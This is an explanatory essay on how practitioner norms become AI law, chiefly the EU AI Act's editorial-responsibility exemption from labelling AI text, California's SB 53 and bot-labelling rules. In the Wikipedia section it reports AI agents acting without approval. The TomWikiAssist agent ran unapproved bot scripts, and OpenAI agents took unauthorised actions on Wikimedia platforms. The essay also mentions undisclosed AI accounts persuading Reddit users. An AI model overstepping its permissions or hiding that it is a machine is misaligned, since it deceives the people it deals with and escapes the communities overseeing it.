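# How practitioner norms around AI get codified into law and what is lost

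## What does it mean for a practitioner norm to become law, and how does it happen?

A practitioner norm is a practice that people in a trade, in a profession or on a platform expect of one another, whether or not any law requires it. Codifying a norm means writing it into binding text, either directly or by reference to another document. A good deal of the law on artificial intelligence (AI) came about this way. Editors took responsibility for what they published long before software could write an article. Some online platforms expected people who ran automated accounts to label them as bots. Researchers started publishing model cards, which briefly describe what an AI model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. AI companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for and respond to severe risks from their most capable models. Website owners used a file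 called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, to keep out. Lawmakers in the European Union or the United States have since given all five norms some legal form, though the United States has dropped one.

### Norms, soft law, standards and binding rules

A practice can be common without being a norm. Most people on a street may walk to work, but nobody minds if a neighbour drives. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how phrasing from AI models spreads through institutions, lists three markers of a norm: people correct those who depart from it, people come to expect it, and someone writes it down. For instance, if teachers pick up model-written phrases for their marking criteria, the phrases become a norm once teachers mark students down for wording things differently and copy the phrases into the rubric. The rubric still isn't law, because it applies to only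 one class and courts and public authorities don't enforce it.

An old shipping case helps explain the other terms. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tows on the same route had taken shelter. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had only their masters' private radio sets, which did not work.

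If masters on that coast had expected one another to carry a working receiver, and had thought less of those who did not, that would have been a norm. A written pledge by the towing companies to fit receivers would have been soft law, which covers written commitments, codes and frameworks that no court enforces directly. A specification from an engineers' association for the receiver's range and upkeep would have been a standard, a technical document that people follow by choice until a law or contract requires them to. A binding rule is text that a public authority can enforce. Congress had written one about ships' radio, but it required a transmitter for calling for help, which could not receive the forecast.

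Soft law has the least effect on the companies where it would matter most, because those that sign a pledge have mostly adopted the practice already. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might govern AI models in use, makes this point about the voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the White House in 2023 and about the companies' own safety policies. It argues that formalising existing practice among the willing produces "a floor that binds only the signatories".

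### The legal ground in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act is a single regulation that applies in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it bans nine practices, including social scoring. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications, and Article 50 adds transparency requirements for certain other systems. It leaves most other systems alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots.

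The European Commission's *Article 3* defines two roles that recur throughout. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and the employer who uses it is a deployer.

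Recitals and later Commission guidelines accompany the Act's binding articles. The recitals, numbered paragraphs at the front of the Act, explain the purpose of the articles and help courts interpret them, but they create no duties by themselves. *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act in practice, including the Article 50 duties, and to take account of the state of the art when it does so. The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the law, but the EU's courts have the final say.

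An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which the law firm Cuatrecasas covers in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), changed several dates in the AI Act's timetable. The Article 50 duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period to 2 December for certain content-generating systems already on the market. The high-risk rules follow in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was partly because the technical standards the Act relies on were not ready.

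The United States has no general law on AI, so federal policy is made largely through executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which the next president can undo. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set out principles for safe AI development. The Trump administration turned toward deregulation, and in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to new models.

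States have legislated in the meantime. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois approved SB 315. Congress could preempt, or displace, these state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

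### Six routes from practice to law

The simplest way to turn a norm into law is to make the practice a legal duty. Under California's SB 53, a developer that releases a new frontier model has to publish the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. These items are familiar from model cards, and the legislators evidently knew this, because a developer can comply by publishing them in "a system card or model card" (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws). Bot labels also became a legal duty.

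A legislator can instead build the norm into a definition or an exemption, which spares those who follow it from a duty without requiring anyone to follow it. The AI Act's labelling rule for AI-written text does this with editorial responsibility, which means being answerable for the selection and publication of content. A publisher need not label the text if it has a human review it and accepts that responsibility.

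SB 53 takes a third approach to safety frameworks by requiring each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own. The statute lists ten topics, such as how the company defines dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft, and the company supplies the content. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Promises that the company could once have dropped quietly now have legal force, but the company still chooses how much to promise. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney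 general's suspicions.

Legislators can keep technical detail out of a statute by referring to a standard. The EU does this through harmonised standards, which the Commission asks European standards bodies to write. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement. California refers to standards more loosely, requiring only that a developer's framework describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

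A code of practice is similar to a standard but carries less legal weight. Under the AI Act, signatories can use this voluntary document to show that they comply, but signing it does not bring the presumption of conformity, which is reserved for harmonised standards, according to the European Parliament note. Under Article 56 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission's AI Office and a board of member states assess whether a code is adequate, and the Commission may then approve it and give it "general validity" across the Union. Independent experts wrote one such code, on marking AI-generated content, with input from hundreds of stakeholders, according to a European Commission (2026) press release. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes companies as substantially shaping the standards and codes that turn the Act's broad requirements into concrete obligations.

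The last route needs no legislator. When someone sues for negligence, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and what others in the trade do is evidence on that question. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. But a defendant who followed custom can still be liable. The classic authority is the tug case, *The Tj Hooper* (1932), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs liable for lacking radio receivers even though only one line had fitted them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required."

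Hand's reasoning also shows that a practice can matter in court before it becomes a norm. A few operators had radios, and that was enough for him to say that "they were right, and the others too slack". *Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), a survey of cases in which parties relied on technical standards, finds the same pattern in modern disputes, where a standard is evidence of reasonable conduct but does not settle what is reasonable. Litigants also use standards to prove that a safer design was possible or that a danger was already known.

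### Why legislators borrow

Legislators usually know less about a new technology than the people who build it. EU negotiators wrote the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models (evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity) in broad terms and left the detail to a code of practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of rules for frontier models by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes this to how new generative AI was. California's legislature also cited the chance to "leverage industry expertise" as one reason for SB 53.

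Existing practice also shows that a rule is workable. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of empirical research, reports that practitioners often find AI regulation too abstract or too hard to implement, and that they are more likely to turn a requirement into lasting practice when it matches how they build and test systems. But a practice at a few very rich companies shows only that very rich companies can afford it. SB 53 accounts for this with a revenue threshold, and the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

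Politics also plays a role, because firms have less reason to fight a law that requires what they already do, and may welcome one that makes their competitors do it too. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. Anthropic endorsed the final bill and noted that it largely matched the company's own practices, while OpenAI and Google did not oppose it.

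But support for the bill was narrower than this suggests. A California Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic in favour, two industry groups opposed (the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress), and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed unless it was amended. Late amendments may have changed some of those positions. On this evidence, writing a practice into law reduces opposition from firms that already follow it more than from associations that represent other firms.

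### Who was copying whom?

The broadest evidence that borrowing is politically useful comes from the same CSIS study, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, which compared nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments that AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a model framework that Anthropic had proposed. Four measures appeared in all nine: developers should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risks they find.

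State bills that stayed near this core became law, and the most ambitious ones failed. California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, would have imposed duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power and auditors, and would have required a means of shutting a model down completely. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the shutdown provision. Milder provisions were dropped too. SB 53 gained a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote. New York's bill originally included that requirement, whistleblower protection and a duty not to release models that pose too high a risk, but the text the governor signed had none of them.

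This pattern comes from a handful of bills, and Illinois is an exception because it approved SB 315 with mandatory outside evaluation still in it. Caroli and Mehta also suggest a "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became the benchmark and other states moved toward it. If so, the later bills are not independent tests of whether mirroring industry helps a bill pass, and may show only that legislators copy bills that have passed elsewhere.

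Caroli and Mehta argue that the frameworks resemble each other because they evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, with largely the same people involved, and not because Europe exported its rules. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani vice-chaired another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views on nearly all the frameworks.

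Safety frameworks only partly fit the account in which companies develop a practice and legislators later write it down. The Seoul commitments probably came out of weeks of bargaining between governments and firms. Anthropic published its framework as a recommendation to legislators while they were debating the state bills, so a close match between that document and a statute could reflect successful lobbying as easily as settled practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* notes that companies also change their practices when they expect a law, before anyone enforces it. Some of the existing practice that legislators found may therefore have been a response to expected legislation.

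### Telling borrowing from coincidence

Two groups facing the same problem can arrive at the same answer separately, so a resemblance between a law and a custom is weak evidence that the law borrowed from the custom. The first check is whether the practice came before the law's text, and ideally before anyone had proposed that text, because companies may adopt practices in anticipation of regulation. If the practice came later, the law did not borrow from it, but an earlier practice is not necessarily the law's source.

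Matching wording is better evidence of borrowing, and matching numbers are better still. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Executive Order 14110, and its $500 million revenue test later appeared in New York's final text and in a Massachusetts bill. Such specific figures are unlikely to recur by chance, but two texts may match because both drew on an earlier source. For example, SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a deadline already familiar from rules on data breaches.

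Sometimes lawmakers name the practice. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages developers of free and open-source AI tools to use "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets". California's legislature declared in SB 53 that the major developers had already established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but added that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Such statements show that the drafters knew of the practice, but not how faithfully they copied it.

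Drafters' own remarks are the most direct evidence, but they need the most careful reading. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, says that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". His office issued it while the bill was awaiting the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous one, so it had a strong reason to present the new bill as modest. In this case the legislature's findings and the dates support the claim, since the Seoul commitments came eight months before Wiener introduced the bill.

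### What to ask of a codified norm

Even when we know that a law borrowed a norm, we still need to ask what the norm was in practice, including who expected it of whom and what happened to people who ignored it. In the tug case, hardly anyone had expected a radio. We also need to ask what the legal text kept. A legislator can copy the outward form of a practice, such as a published document, without the judgement that went into it or the colleagues who would have complained about a bad document.

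The remaining question is what happened after the law passed, as officials interpreted it, companies adjusted to it and legislators perhaps amended or repealed it. Even a law that succeeds on paper can fail at this stage through symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt the forms the law requires without changing the conduct it was meant to change. The sociologist Lauren Edelman documented this in American personnel departments after the antidiscrimination laws, and Ari Waldman later found it in corporate privacy work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* suggests that it may already have begun in AI.

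## How did editorial responsibility become an exemption from AI labelling in the EU?

By long custom, an editor answers for everything a newspaper prints, whoever wrote it. Even if a reporter got a fact wrong or a news agency supplied the whole story, the editor chose to run it. Norwegian editors and newspaper owners wrote this down in 1953, in a declaration that gives the editor personal and full responsibility for the paper's contents. Sweden's constitution requires every newspaper to appoint a responsible editor, who alone answers in court for what appears in it, including articles the editor never read.

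Most complaints never reach a court. In many European countries the press runs a press council, which hears complaints from the public and judges them against a code of ethics. Norway's council cannot fine anyone, but its member newspapers have agreed to print rulings against them, so readers and competitors learn of the mistake. The norm of editorial responsibility therefore gives readers a person to blame and a place to complain, but little information about how an article was produced. Newspapers do not usually tell readers, for example, which sentences a sub-editor rewrote.

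Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act uses editorial responsibility for a new purpose, as a condition for exemption from AI labelling. Deployers must disclose when AI generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

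### From television schedules to the AI Act

Editorial responsibility became a term of EU law through television. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which coordinates national rules on broadcasting and video on demand, defines it as effective control over selecting programmes and organising them in a schedule or catalogue. Among producers, channels and cable operators, the company with that control bears a broadcaster's duties. A channel that picks the films and decides when to show them has editorial responsibility, and the cable operator that carries the channel does not. The definition does not settle whether the channel is liable in national courts for what a film contains.

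The European Media Freedom Act of 2024, a regulation that protects media independence, extended the definition to print. Article 2(8) defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of "programmes or press publications", again regardless of liability under national law.

The same regulation gave publishers a separate reason to have people review AI text. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that Article 18 requires very large online platforms to give a media company their reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting its content. To qualify for this protection, the company must declare, among other things, that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A newspaper that publishes unreviewed AI text under a clear label can therefore comply with the AI Act and still be unable to make this declaration.

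The AI Act uses the phrase "editorial responsibility" without defining it. The European Commission explains the term in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The Commission wants the term read in line with media law but treats it as a distinct concept that can also apply outside the media. It also requires whoever holds editorial responsibility to hold "the ultimate legal responsibility" for the publication, a point that media law leaves open. A chemical company, for example, would struggle to show editorial responsibility in the media-law sense because it selects no programmes and runs no newspaper. But it bears legal responsibility for the reports on its website, and that can be enough under the AI Act.

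### How the exemption got into the Act

The Commission wrote little about AI-written text in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal's references to AI-generated content largely concerned deepfakes, which are images or audio that impersonate real people (Reuters, in The Japan Times, 2023).

Early proposals in the European Parliament would have classed some AI systems used by professional newsrooms as high-risk. In the Parliament's draft report of April 2022, the two members in charge of the file, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating "editorial content written by AI" as high-risk because of its potential to deceive. Makers of such systems would have faced the strict requirements for high-risk AI as well as transparency duties. PwC's summary, *The Draft Report for the Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives novels and news articles as examples of such content. The rapporteur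 of the European Parliament's culture committee (2022) wanted the high-risk list to include systems that create or spread machine-generated articles for news outlets.

Editorial responsibility then appeared as a ground for exemption from the high-risk list in Amendment 3237, from Tudorache and colleagues. The amendment kept human-seeming AI text on the list but exempted systems if their output always "undergoes human review" and a person or organisation in the Union "is liable or holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it. The article *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage* quotes this wording and a parallel amendment from Benifei and colleagues, which exempted artistic and fictional work but had no exception for editors.

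The European Parliament's two rapporteurs circulated a compromise on 6 February 2023. It treated AI text that readers could mistake for human writing as high-risk, according to PYMNTS, citing the news site Euractiv. Euractiv also reported an exemption for text that a human had reviewed and for which someone was legally liable. Critics objected that the high-risk entry would cover ChatGPT and even writing aids such as Grammarly. By late April the rapporteurs had deleted the entry, Table.Media reported.

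The final Act does not list AI-written text as high-risk, but Article 50(4) imposes a lighter duty to label it, with an exemption that closely follows Amendment 3237. Both texts require human review and refer to a natural or legal person who holds editorial responsibility for the publication, but the negotiators added "or editorial control" as an alternative to review and dropped the condition that the responsible person be in the Union. They settled the final text in closed meetings, so the similarity does not prove who carried the wording over, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Editorial responsibility would have taken an AI tool off the high-risk list under the amendment, whereas under the Act it exempts a publisher from telling readers that it used one.

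### What the Commission counts as review

The exemption matters because the European Commission reads the labelling duty broadly. A text counts as published once a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall, but a memo on a company's internal network does not count. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The duty therefore covers an AI-written article on a lifestyle website comparing diets for a particular disease, but not an AI-written fantasy novel.

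To claim the exemption, a publisher first needs human review or editorial control. Human review means a "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible entity, such as an editor-in-chief, actually uses its authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. The Act requires only one of the two, but the Commission also includes fact-checking in editorial control. Correcting the spelling does not qualify, nor does an automated check, an editorial policy that exists only on paper, or quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content.

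The guidelines require more of human review than some lawyers had expected. Before they were published, the law firm Taylor Wessing described human review as a limited compliance check that ends in approval or rejection, and said that only editorial control involved real engagement with the content. Under the guidelines, a reviewer may still simply approve or reject the content, but only after examining its substance.

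The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. If a newsroom uses AI to rewrite an approved article for different groups of readers, for example, it would have to label the rewritten versions or have someone review them too.

The publisher must also be able to identify who holds editorial responsibility, whether an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The Commission adds that the identity and contact details of this person, organisation or function should be easy to find, for instance in a website's legal information or a printed colophon. The legal basis for publishing these details is weaker than for the review. Media and Journalism Research Center's *Who has to say it was AI?*, the outline of a study of how European newsrooms apply the rule, notes that the law itself does not appear to require an outlet to name its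 responsible editor. A publisher that names nobody would depart from the guidelines, but a court might still find that it had complied with the Act.

### A newspaper summary and a company report

Suppose a newspaper uses an AI tool to summarise a reporter's article about a town council vote on the local swimming pool, and publishes the summary on its public website. The newspaper is the deployer, and its journalists are not separate deployers as long as they work under its instructions. Because the summary informs the public about local politics, which is a matter of public interest, the newspaper must label it unless the exemption applies.

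A desk editor checks an AI-generated summary against the article and finds that the model has turned a vote to consult residents into a vote to close the pool. The editor corrects the sentence and publishes. The newspaper does not need to label the summary, because someone with the right knowledge checked the facts and had the power to reject the text, and because the publishing company is legally responsible and its name and contact details are on the website.

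The newspaper must label the summary if the editor approves only the reporter's article and the tool adds the summary automatically, because nobody has reviewed the summary. It must also label the summary if the reporter updates the story after the editor has approved the summary and the tool then rewrites it.

Suppose a listed company uses AI to write its sustainability report and posts it online for investors. The European Commission counts investor information as a matter of public interest, so the company must label the report unless it qualifies for the exemption. Its compliance department checks the emissions figures against company records, corrects two of them and approves the text. The company bears legal responsibility for the report and publishes a contact address. It therefore qualifies for the exemption and doesn't have to label the report. If the department had only corrected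 the grammar, the company would have needed a label.

The compliance officer and the newspaper editor pass the same test, but the compliance officer works for the company the report describes, while press codes commonly expect an editor to keep a distance from the people the paper covers. A reader who finds the newspaper's summary misleading can complain to a press council. The report's readers have no such body, although financial regulators may act if a company misleads investors.

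### The dispute over Measure 5.3

Readers cannot tell from a text alone whether an editor has checked it. In December 2025, the independent experts drafting the code of practice on AI-generated content proposed to address this by requiring records. Under Measure 5.3 of their first draft, a deployer relying on the exemption would have to document the identity of the person with editorial responsibility, the review measures, the date of approval and a reference to the final approved version, according to the cultural-sector website Creatives Unite. Without these records, the deployer would still have to label the text. The law firm Cooley also told companies, in *EU AI Act* (2025), to expect logs identifying the human reviewer.

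The date and the reference to the final version allowed an authority to compare the approved text with the published one and see whether anything had changed after sign-off. Without them, the rule on late AI changes is hard to enforce.

The journalists' unions of Sweden and Norway, countries with a strong tradition of editorial responsibility, objected to the proposal in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, calling it an "unacceptable formalisation and documentation obligation". They argued that law and press ethics already governed editorial control, so outlets with editorial responsibility posed a much lower risk of harm. They also argued that requiring newspapers to keep records in order to use an exemption meant for journalism would give the state indirect oversight of editorial decisions. They proposed that authorities presume that certain media outlets with legal responsibility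 for their content also exercise editorial control.

The unions had reason to worry about who would read the records, because national market surveillance authorities, which mostly police product rules, enforce much of Article 50. Under Measure 5.3, such an authority could have asked a newspaper who approved an article criticising the government, and when. But the records would have contained little beyond names, dates and procedures, and nothing about sources or the reasons for a decision. They would also have been weak proof of what the exemption requires, because an editor can log an approval without having read the text.

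The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gave the unions most of what they wanted. Media service providers, as defined in the European Media Freedom Act, may rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards if they are subject to editorial standards and to media regulation or self-regulation. Other signatories must adopt a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for reviewing text, and must publish contact details if these are not already public.

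Nobody has to document the review of any particular text. The unions had argued from press freedom, but this also applies to a supermarket chain that signs the code. The experts did not keep Measure 5.3 for publishers outside the media, even though the argument about editorial independence is much weaker there.

The final code leaves open, even for newspapers, whether a quick glance is enough review. A newspaper that normally just glances over short summaries could cite the code, which accepts existing procedures, while an authority could cite the guidelines, which rule out cursory approval. A court could still decide that a glance is too little even if the newspaper had signed the code.

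### A duty to readers as a reason not to tell them

Editors are responsible to their readers, and Article 50(4) lets publishers cite that responsibility as a reason not to tell readers about their use of AI. Whether this distorts the norm depends on what the label is for. If it is meant to warn people about text that nobody takes responsibility for, the exemption makes sense, because an editor has checked the facts and someone will answer for mistakes. Readers then lose little by not knowing which software produced the first draft.

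Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated journalism*, doubt that accuracy can be the purpose of labelling. People also write misleading articles, so a reader cannot tell from the words "generated by AI" whether to trust a text. The remaining argument for labels is that people have a moral right to know when they are reading a machine's work, and an editor's check does not change who or what wrote it. The researchers also ask whether newsrooms publish anything without some editorial control, since a loose reading of the exemption would leave almost nothing to label. They propose limiting it to text that a journalist has transformed so much that it no longer counts as AI-generated.

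The Commission did not adopt that limit. It requires real engagement from the reviewer, which narrows the loophole. But the reviewer needs only the power to change the text, so if the facts are right, an editor can publish the model's text unchanged and without a label.

A survey of readers lends some support to the critics. Piasecki and colleagues asked 227 people in the Netherlands whether they would feel manipulated if AI had written their news instead of a journalist and nobody had told them. About 60% agreed and 21.5% disagreed. But the question did not mention an editor checking the article, so the result shows how people feel about undisclosed AI writing in general, not about the articles the exemption covers. The survey also predates the rule's application by at least two years.

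A more recent experiment, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), compared disclosures of different lengths with 34 news readers. Prajod (2026) recounts in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* that detailed notices describing human oversight, editorial accountability and ways to report errors led to lower trust than one-line labels did. The one-line labels did not reduce trust compared with no disclosure, though Prajod argues that they can prompt readers to search the text for traces of AI. Of the 34 readers, 24 wanted governments to regulate disclosure in news. With so few participants, the true share could be little more than half, but the answers do not suggest that readers see editorial oversight as a substitute for disclosure.

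These findings give newspapers little commercial reason to volunteer details. The longer notices give readers much the same information that the exemption depends on, that a human checked the text and an identifiable editor is responsible for it. Publishing this next to each article seems to make readers more suspicious. Some participants preferred a small button that opens the details, or a single statement about how the outlet uses AI, and the Act leaves newspapers free to offer either.

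### What happens in newsrooms

Publishers with no legal duty to disclose AI use seldom do so. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used detection software on about 250,000 articles from US newspapers. The software flagged roughly 9% of the recent ones as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates at smaller local papers. Such software makes mistakes, and no general American law requires newspapers to label AI text, so the figure cannot be applied to Europe. The study does suggest that professional custom alone had not produced much disclosure.

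Europe has little comparable evidence since the rule began to apply in August. The Media and Journalism Research Center is starting with a small group of outlets in Hungary, Romania and Germany, auditing what they publish and conducting a survey and interviews. It has ruled out detection tools as unreliable. Its *AI transparency in European news media* (2026) notes that some organisations label generously as a matter of policy, so a label does not imply weak editing. An article without a label is even harder to interpret, because an outsider cannot tell whether a person wrote it, the subject falls outside the rule, an editor reviewed it properly, or the publisher broke the law.

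This weakens enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, but a missing label gives a reader no such grounds. Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative, though they will find no record of the individual review unless the publisher chose to keep one. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) makes the related point that formal responsibility for the news does not guarantee control over the decisions that shape it. An editor may be answerable for hundreds of AI summaries a day and have time to read only a few.

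Supporters of the exemption can reply that it extends responsibility to publishers who had none. Before August 2026, someone could run an anonymous website full of AI-generated articles on EU policy without checking any facts. Now that person must either label the articles or have a competent reviewer examine them and accept legal responsibility, and either option leaves readers better off.

The reply is less convincing for listed companies and public agencies, which were already legally responsible for what they published. They can claim the exemption by fact-checking, which many of them presumably did anyway. Claiming it does not subject them to the institutions that enforce the norm in the press. A newspaper editor who approves a false story faces a press council and the contempt of other editors, while a company's compliance officer has only an employer to satisfy.

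### A doctor in place of an editor

California adopted a similar exemption in medicine but kept it tied to the profession. Its Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030), in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills. No disclaimer is needed if a human licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

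California's exemption from the disclaimer covers only reviewers whom a licensing body can discipline. If a clinic's software drafts a note explaining a blood test, the patient receives it without a disclaimer when a nurse practitioner has read and approved it. The disclaimer stays if a receptionist approves the note, however carefully. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone with relevant knowledge and judgement can review a text, and any organisation can hold responsibility for it.

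California's AB 3030 sets a lower standard for the review than the EU does. It does not require fact-checking, and it has no rule for messages that software changes after approval. A doctor who skims fifty drafts between appointments could plausibly claim to have read and reviewed them all. Like readers in the EU, the patient does not learn that AI drafted the message. But the patient usually knows which practice sent it, can ask about it at the next visit, and can complain to the board that licensed the doctor.

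## How did the practice of labelling bots become a legal duty?

The European and Californian exemptions for reviewed text apply to writing that someone checks before readers see it. But bots answer, edit and argue in real time, often from accounts that look like anyone else's, so people dealing with them may want to know immediately that no human is typing. Wikipedia's volunteers faced this problem early, because a bot first edited the encyclopedia in 2002, and the rules they wrote cover much more than labelling.

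### Wikipedia's rules for bots

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits pages without a person deciding on each change, for instance to undo vandalism. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators must apply before running one, state exactly what it will do and point to discussions in which other editors supported the task. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, normally allows a short trial, watches the edits and then approves or declines. An approval covers only the task in the application, so operators usually have to apply again before giving the bot a new one.

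The bot must edit from its own account, whose name should make the automation clear, usually by ending in "Bot". The account's user page must identify the operator, who is responsible for every edit and must repair any damage. Officials then add a "bot" flag, which loosens some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. By custom, the bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. The policy generally rules out unsupervised spelling corrections, because some apparent mistakes are correct in context. Any administrator may block an account that runs automated tasks without approval.

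Labelling a bot is not enough to comply with these rules. In March 2026 volunteers flagged articles by an account called TomWikiAssist as AI-written. The account then disclosed on its user page that an AI agent operated it, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, but an editor blocked it anyway. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) attributes the block to the account's use of unapproved bot scripts. The agent conceded on its blog that it had not applied for approval.

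The case also showed a gap in the rule on operators. The agent volunteered a full name for the person behind it, and editors could not tell whether the name was correct or whom to hold responsible for revealing it. The whole system also depends on someone noticing the bot. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI agents on its platforms (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). None of them had the community's approval, though most of the edits were tests on practice pages that ordinary readers never see, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026).

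### Labels on Telegram, Twitter and Reddit

Telegram, a messaging app, shows the word "bot" in a chat where a human account would show when its owner was last online. Telegram's *Bots* explains that a bot's username normally ends in "bot" and that a bot cannot message people first. A developer registers a bot by messaging another bot, and nobody has to agree that the new one is useful. Telegram hosts more than 10 million bots. Businesses can have a bot answer customers from a personal account.

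Twitter began testing an "Automated" label in 2021. 9to5Mac reported that the label was optional at first, and Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it* explains that the company rewarded labelled bots by exempting them from its audits. The company, now called X, has since made the label compulsory. X's *About automated account labels* also requires each automated account to stay connected to a human-run account, so that people can see who manages it. This is the closest any of the three platforms comes to Wikipedia's responsible operator.

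Reddit has put an "[App]" label on the profiles of automated accounts since 31 March 2026. Developers register their bots to get the label, and Reddit may ask an account that behaves like a machine to confirm that a person is behind it, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Social Media Today traces the change to an experiment by University of Zurich researchers, who ran AI accounts in Reddit debates without telling the other users. The accounts changed more minds than human commenters did, and the users were furious when they found out.

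Twitter and Reddit introduced these labels after California passed its bot law in 2018, so legislators cannot have copied them. Wikipedia's policy and Telegram's 2015 label are older, but the law's text mentions neither. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), attributes the 2018 law to fear of bots that deceptively influenced sales and politics. California also had a model in its telephone law. Before a caller using an automatic dialling device plays a recorded message, a live person must name the business, ask whether the recipient agrees to listen and mention any artificial voice. The legislators may therefore have thought of a bot label without looking at what platforms did.

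### What California prohibited in 2018

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), or SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. It defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the posts or actions do not come from a person. The law applies only if someone uses a bot intending to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message. The deception must also be meant to bring about a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

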